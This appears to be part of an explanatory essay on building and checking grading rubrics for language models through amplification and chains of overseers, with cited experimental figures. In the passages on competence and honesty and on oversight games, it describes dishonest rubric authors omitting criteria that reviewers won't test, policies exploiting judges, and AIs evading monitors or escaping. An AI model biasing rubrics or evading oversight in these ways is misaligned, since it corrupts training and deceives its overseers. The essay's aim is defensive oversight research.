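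A second author who has not seen the first rubric can supply the other list that a reviewer needs. It can reveal false criteria where the two rubrics contradict each other, and missing ones where only one author has thought of something. The overlap even gives a rough estimate of what both have missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. If the authors write $n_1$ and $n_2$ sound criteria and share $m$ of them, the estimated number of sound criteria is

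$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one rubric author lists ten criteria and another lists eight, with five in common, the estimated total is 16. Together they have found 13, so about three are still missing. This assumes that the authors think of criteria independently and that all criteria are equally easy to think of. Two models with similar training will tend to overlook the same things, so the true number missing is probably higher.

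### Competence and honesty

A rubric author may be untrustworthy because it lacks knowledge or because it has aims the developer doesn't share. Benchmark scores help detect the first problem but provide almost no evidence about the second. A more competent author makes fewer accidental omissions, but if it is dishonest, it is also better at choosing omissions that a reviewer won't notice.

Testing a rubric on labelled answers is less reliable against deliberate omissions than accidental ones. If a missing criterion matters for 1% of answers, a random sample of 36 labelled answers will contain no such case about 70% of the time, so the test can easily miss even an accidental omission. A larger sample would probably reveal it. But an author that can predict which questions the developer will test can write sound rubrics for those and leave the criterion out of the others. The developer should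 therefore choose the test questions after the author has finished, and include serious failures even if they are rare.

A second author helps guard against dishonesty only if it doesn't share the first author's aims. Two copies of one model may leave out the same criterion without communicating. A model from another developer is a better choice, and a model rewarded for finding faults in the first author's rubric is better still.

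None of these experiments used an author that was trying to deceive the developer. The nearest evidence comes from *When Rubrics Backfire*, which Asgari and colleagues cite. It reports that edited rubrics passed standard validation but shifted a judge's preferences by up to 27.9% in the areas the edits targeted. Models trained on those preferences picked up the shift. A dishonest author could presumably bias a rubric in the same way.

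This kind of harm can occur without deliberate cheating. Asgari and colleagues point out that when a model revises a rubric for grading its own family of models, the rubric can take on that family's preferences. A policy trained on the rubric is then rewarded for agreeing with other models in its family.

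## Whether rubric writing can be built up through successive models

Evaluating a strong model requires a strong rubric author, but a strong author is hard to check. The reviewer would have to be about as capable as the author, and would then need checking too. One way to avoid this regress is to start with a model weak enough for people to check, then use each checked model to help supervise a slightly more capable one.

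### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call their version of this idea iterated amplification. A person $H$ uses several copies of a model $X$ to help answer a question that is too hard for $H$ to answer alone. The person thinks of a subquestion, a copy of $X$ answers it, and the person uses the answer to choose the next subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person combines the answers into an answer to the original question. $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ denotes the person and the copies working together.

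$X$ is then trained to give the combined system's answers by itself. At first $X$ answers at random, so the person can only answer questions that need no help. Once $X$ has learned those answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and $X$ then learns those answers too. This works only if a person coordinating several copies of $X$ does better than one copy alone.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles. In one, $X$ has to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle. If $X$ can already follow ten repetitions, two calls to $X$ are enough for twenty. A short program, standing in for the person, supplied only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split each kind of puzzle. $X$ learned the puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on tens of millions of correct answers.

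These results show that the training procedure can work when the splits are good. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't establish that people can find good splits for real problems.

### From answers to rubrics

Amplification could produce rubrics in the same way. Suppose a doctor and a model that people have already checked write the bicarbonate rubric together. The doctor asks how to calculate the deficit, what happens if treatment corrects all of it at once, and what else bicarbonate changes in the blood. The model answers the last question by mentioning potassium, which the doctor had forgotten and the model might not have brought up unasked. The doctor turns this into a criterion. A judge then uses the rubric to grade or train a more capable model. If the new model passes its checks, it helps the doctor write rubrics for the next one.

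*RuACT* (2026), a method for training models with rubrics, provides some evidence that asking the right question can get much better answers from a model. It tested 100 cases in which none of eight answers from Qwen3-4B satisfied a medical criterion. New answers satisfied the criterion 1.1% of the time. General instructions raised this to only 3.4%, but stating the criterion in the prompt raised it to 91.3%. Some of these answers may only have mentioned the required item, but the model could evidently produce much more than it did without being told the criterion.

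An ordinary rubric uses only a small part of amplification. The author usually splits the task once, before any answer exists, and the judge can't ask further questions. An amplified doctor could ask whether an unexpected first dose is safe, while a judge with a finished rubric can only compare the dose with 150 mEq. *CriticGen* (2026) reduces this difference by writing a new rubric for each pair of question and answer, aimed at mistakes that answer may contain. But the judge then no longer applies the same criteria to two answers to the same question.

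### Splitting criteria recursively

Another way to bring rubrics closer to amplification is to keep splitting the criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model reads eight sample answers and proposes criteria. If more than two of the answers satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The method discards criteria that repeat others or that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and it stops after 15 rejected proposals. Rubrics grow from about 7 criteria to about 20.

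Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, with the same model as author and judge.

| How the model wrote the rubric | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| From the question alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| After reading sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| With recursive splitting, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| With recursive splitting, weights corrected for overlap | 73.3% | 64.8% |

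GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B were both worse judges with rubrics written from the question alone than with no rubric. Most of GPT-4o's improvement over those rubrics came from reading sample answers, and recursive splitting with corrected weights added another 6.5 points. Llama-3.1-405B did better with a rubric than without one only when the rubric was recursive.

GPT-4o also had help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote half of the sample answers. When GPT-4o wrote all of them, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. The rule for discarding criteria also makes a chain of authors difficult, because it relies on the stronger model's answers being better. A developer who assumed this of each new model would be assuming part of what the rubric is supposed to test.

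*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the experts' criteria a model covers when it repeatedly splits broad topics into narrower ones, forming a tree. The tree covered 57.4% of them, compared with 52.2% for a flat list. But the tree takes more calls to the model, and flat lists made with the same number of calls covered 56.8%. When a second model measured coverage, the tree's lead over these lists was 2.8 points. Splitting seems to help a little, but on both measures the tree missed more than 40% of the experts' criteria.

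Recursive splitting can also keep a rubric useful while a model trains on it. In *RuACT*, a model splits criteria that all eight of the policy's current answers satisfy into narrower ones, and keeps only those that separate the answers. It kept only 21% of about 93,500 proposals. On new answers, the narrower criteria raised agreement between the grades and an independent judge's view of quality from 57.7% to 60.8%. When these criteria were shuffled, the grades separated slightly more answers, but agreement fell to 53.6%, so a criterion that separates answers doesn't necessarily rank them correctly. During training, the share of proposed criteria that every answer satisfied rose from 43% to 54%, so useful distinctions became harder to find.

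Splitting criteria refines topics already in the rubric. A rubric about the formula and the patient data could be split many times without producing a criterion about potassium. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) lets the rubric author add new criteria as well as split old ones, but the rubric author still has to think of the missing topic.

### What a chain of authors loses

Small losses appeared even in the shuffle puzzles. To follow twenty shuffles, the combined system needs two correct answers about ten, so it was slightly less accurate than $X$ was on the easier puzzles. A chain of rubric authors could lose criteria in a similar way. Suppose that each author passes on 90% of the criteria that matter, and that the next author knows only what it receives. After five steps, the share that remains is

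$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

Each author would look fairly reliable on its own, but about four in ten of the necessary criteria would be gone.

Review at each step could repair some of this. If each author keeps a share $k$ of the criteria and reviewers restore a share $r$ of those it loses, coverage after $n$ steps is

$$\left(k + (1-k)\,r\right)^n$$

Two experiments suggest what $r$ might be. When Chen and colleagues had models review answer keys, the models found about 9% of the omissions. *SkillCoach* (2026) did better by repeatedly revising rubrics that grade how AI agents carry out tasks. On 50 test cases, the revisions raised coverage of the key points in a human reference from 71.6 to 83.7 out of 100, which closes 43% of the gap to full coverage.

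| Share of losses that review restores | Coverage after five steps |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| 9%, as in the answer keys | 62% |
| 43%, as in SkillCoach | 75% |
| 79% | 90% |

To keep coverage at 90% after five steps, reviewers would have to restore about four fifths of the lost coverage at each step. They would need to find missing criteria as well as false ones, and their blind spots would have to differ from the author's. They would also have to keep doing this as the models become more capable, and by the fifth step people may no longer be able to list the key points themselves. Reviewers would then need evidence from outside the chain, such as what happened to patients who received the recommended treatment.

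The calculation may be too pessimistic, because a new author has knowledge of its own and may know about potassium even if no earlier author mentioned it. However, the earlier checks give no reason to trust a criterion that comes from the new model alone. The calculation may also be too optimistic, because more capable models can make new kinds of mistakes, and evaluating them can then require criteria that earlier rubrics never contained.

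Developers can at least protect the criteria that people have approved. In *EvoRubric* (2026), one model writes both the answers and additional criteria, but a fixed set of base criteria always counts towards the grade. A chain of models could carry approved criteria forward in the same way. Ding and colleagues use a looser safeguard, a reward that keeps the rubrics close to human-defined standards of quality while the criteria change.

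A separate safeguard is to inspect the models themselves. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which the person also inspects the current model, with that model's help, whenever its training target changes. In a chain of rubric authors, this would mean examining each model for bad aims before it helps write a rubric, instead of relying only on its grades.

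How easily people can review a rubric also depends on what training teaches its author to write. In *EvoLM*, the trained author put 80% of the weight for one mathematics problem on a single criterion, that the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48 has an area of 144. Criteria that contain a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3% of the total. Such criteria are easy for a weak judge to apply, but a reviewer who can't solve the problem has to trust that the value is correct. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) tracks a rubric for a similar rectangle problem. Midway through training, its author also listed intermediate steps, such as the equation $A = 24x - x^2$, which a reviewer can check.

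### How many steps should a chain have?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculate when a chain of overseers works better than a single one. They begin with games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent that is usually more capable. To measure general capability, they use Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They also give each model separate Elo scores for its skill as overseer and as opponent in each game. If these are $E_G$ for the overseer and $E_H$ for the opponent, the overseer wins with probability

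$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer that is 400 points behind in the game itself wins one time in eleven. With a 400-point gap in general capability, its chance of winning can be higher or lower than that, because a game may favour one side, and general capability may improve skill at one role more than at the other.

| Game | Overseer's task | Success at a general gap of 400 points |
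|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden harmful function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The result for debate is less impressive than it looks, since a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time.

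These figures already assume the best number of steps for each game. The first overseer supervises a slightly stronger model, which supervises the next, and so on up to the target model. Every step must succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' probabilities of success. Adding steps narrows each gap between overseer and supervised model but creates more chances to fail.

A worked example with their formula shows when the extra steps are worthwhile. In both cases, the target is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general capability adds one point of skill in either role. An overseer facing an equally capable opponent has a 400-point advantage in the first case and no advantage in the second.

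| Steps | Success with the advantage | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Four steps are best when overseers have the advantage, but otherwise every added step makes matters worse. A chain can therefore build on an existing advantage but can't create one. For rubrics, this means that an author and its reviewers must be better at catching mistakes than an equally capable model is at getting mistakes past them. This condition probably holds for the criteria for a school timetable, but it is much less clear that it holds for those for a long scientific argument.

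The success rates are weak evidence about rubrics. Nobody in these games writes criteria, and the opponents are instructed to deceive, which is a harsher test than ordinary mistakes. The players were models such as GPT-4o, which newer models have surpassed. Engels and colleagues also played only single steps and calculated the results for chains by multiplying the probabilities. This assumes that steps fail independently, but a biased author could pass its bias on to every author after it.

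### Passing on judgement that is hard to write down

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how much of an expert's judgement a rubric can convey on "fuzzy" tasks, which have no objective test of success. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI alignment experiments. A stronger Claude Opus model acted as the expert, and a copy of the evaluated model graded most of the answers.

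Training directly on the expert's scores set the upper limit. The table gives the share of the possible improvement that cheaper methods achieved.

| Grading during training | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Weak judge with rubrics by the expert | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Weak judge fine-tuned on the expert's assessments | 80–100% | 100% |

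The expert wrote its rubrics after reading answers and comparing its own assessments with the weak judge's. It revised them when the policy began to exploit them, but revisions after the first round of training brought little further improvement. For the experiment plans, the rubrics did no better than the expert's original instructions. Fine-tuning the judge worked far better, though it usually needed more of the expert's time. Ye and Benton also found that a judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores, without its written reasons, became exploitable within 200 training steps.

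This result is discouraging for a chain of models that passes on only written criteria. The expert here was stronger than both the judge and the policy and could keep revising, yet most of the possible improvement was still not achieved. The experiments cover only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and each rubric covered all questions of a kind. In the story task, though, separate rubrics for each question did worse.

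Each model in the chain could pass on a trained judge along with its rubric. The judge would have learned some of what the author couldn't put into words. But people can't read what a judge has learned and remove the errors, so they would have to test it on answers whose quality they already know.

### Combining oversight with generalization

A judge trained on an expert's assessments has to apply what it learned to new answers. Weak-to-strong generalization also depends on this. Burns and colleagues found that a strong student trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can do better than the supervisor. Amplification makes the supervisor stronger, while weak-to-strong generalization is meant to get better results from a supervisor that remains weak. Ansh argues in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that these are compatible approaches to the same problem.

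*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* gives an example of how generalization could help. Developers want a model to tell the truth about questions that people can't answer, so they train it on questions people can answer and aim for it to generalize the concept of truth. For rubrics, a person with model assistants could write and check criteria for the questions they can still handle. Developers would then train a stronger model on these rubrics and have it write criteria for harder questions. If this worked, building up rubric writing through successive models could take fewer, larger steps.

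The training questions can be hard. Cryptography may be as difficult as AI safety research, but people are better at checking work in it. A model that learned to write rubrics for cryptography would have to generalize to another field, but that may be easier than generalizing to much harder problems.

However, a dishonest author might write good rubrics only for questions that people can check. Amplification offers some protection because it extends checking to harder questions, so developers should use it wherever they can and rely on generalization only for the questions it can't reach.

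### Tasks that do not split well

Some tasks may not divide into parts that a less capable supervisor can handle. Judging whether a research idea is promising, for instance, may depend on a feel for the field that nobody can reduce to subquestions. In TASTE, models judged proposals poorly even with the researchers' own instructions.

Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a problem among copies of the model only has to help a little. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, which suits problems that a team of people couldn't divide among themselves. For example, a person comparing two designs for a transit system could ask about costs, passengers and risks, then decide how much each should count. They also point out that the trained model can learn to consider the problem as a whole,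 since the split matters only for producing the training answers.

This last reply doesn't apply to rubrics. In amplification, developers can discard the split after training, but a rubric judge keeps grading by the separate criteria. If the criteria capture a task badly, a policy trained on them learns that flawed version of the task.

Some errors are visible only in the whole answer. A treatment plan may give the right dose of every drug but combine two that are dangerous together. A rubric could include a criterion for each pair, but a plan with ten parts has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so an author can't write one for every combination.

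Qian and colleagues found a related problem when a judge uses a tree of criteria to decide what to check. In one test, answers had flaws in several branches of the tree, and the judge had to identify exactly which criteria they violated. It succeeded 23.9% of the time when it checked every criterion separately, but only 16.4% when it first chose which branches to inspect, because one wrong choice could make it miss every flaw in a branch. The rate rose to 28.2% when the judge checked every criterion and was also shown where each one sat in the tree.

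Rubric authors can add criteria about the answer as a whole. *CriticGen* includes checks for contradictions and for whether the conclusion follows from the earlier steps. Qian and colleagues also review the complete rubric after splitting, because splits that are each sound can still leave out a requirement. For the treatment plan, a final reader could go through the whole answer and ask a model about any combination that looks suspicious. That would catch the dangerous drug combination only if the reader or the model checked the two drugs together.
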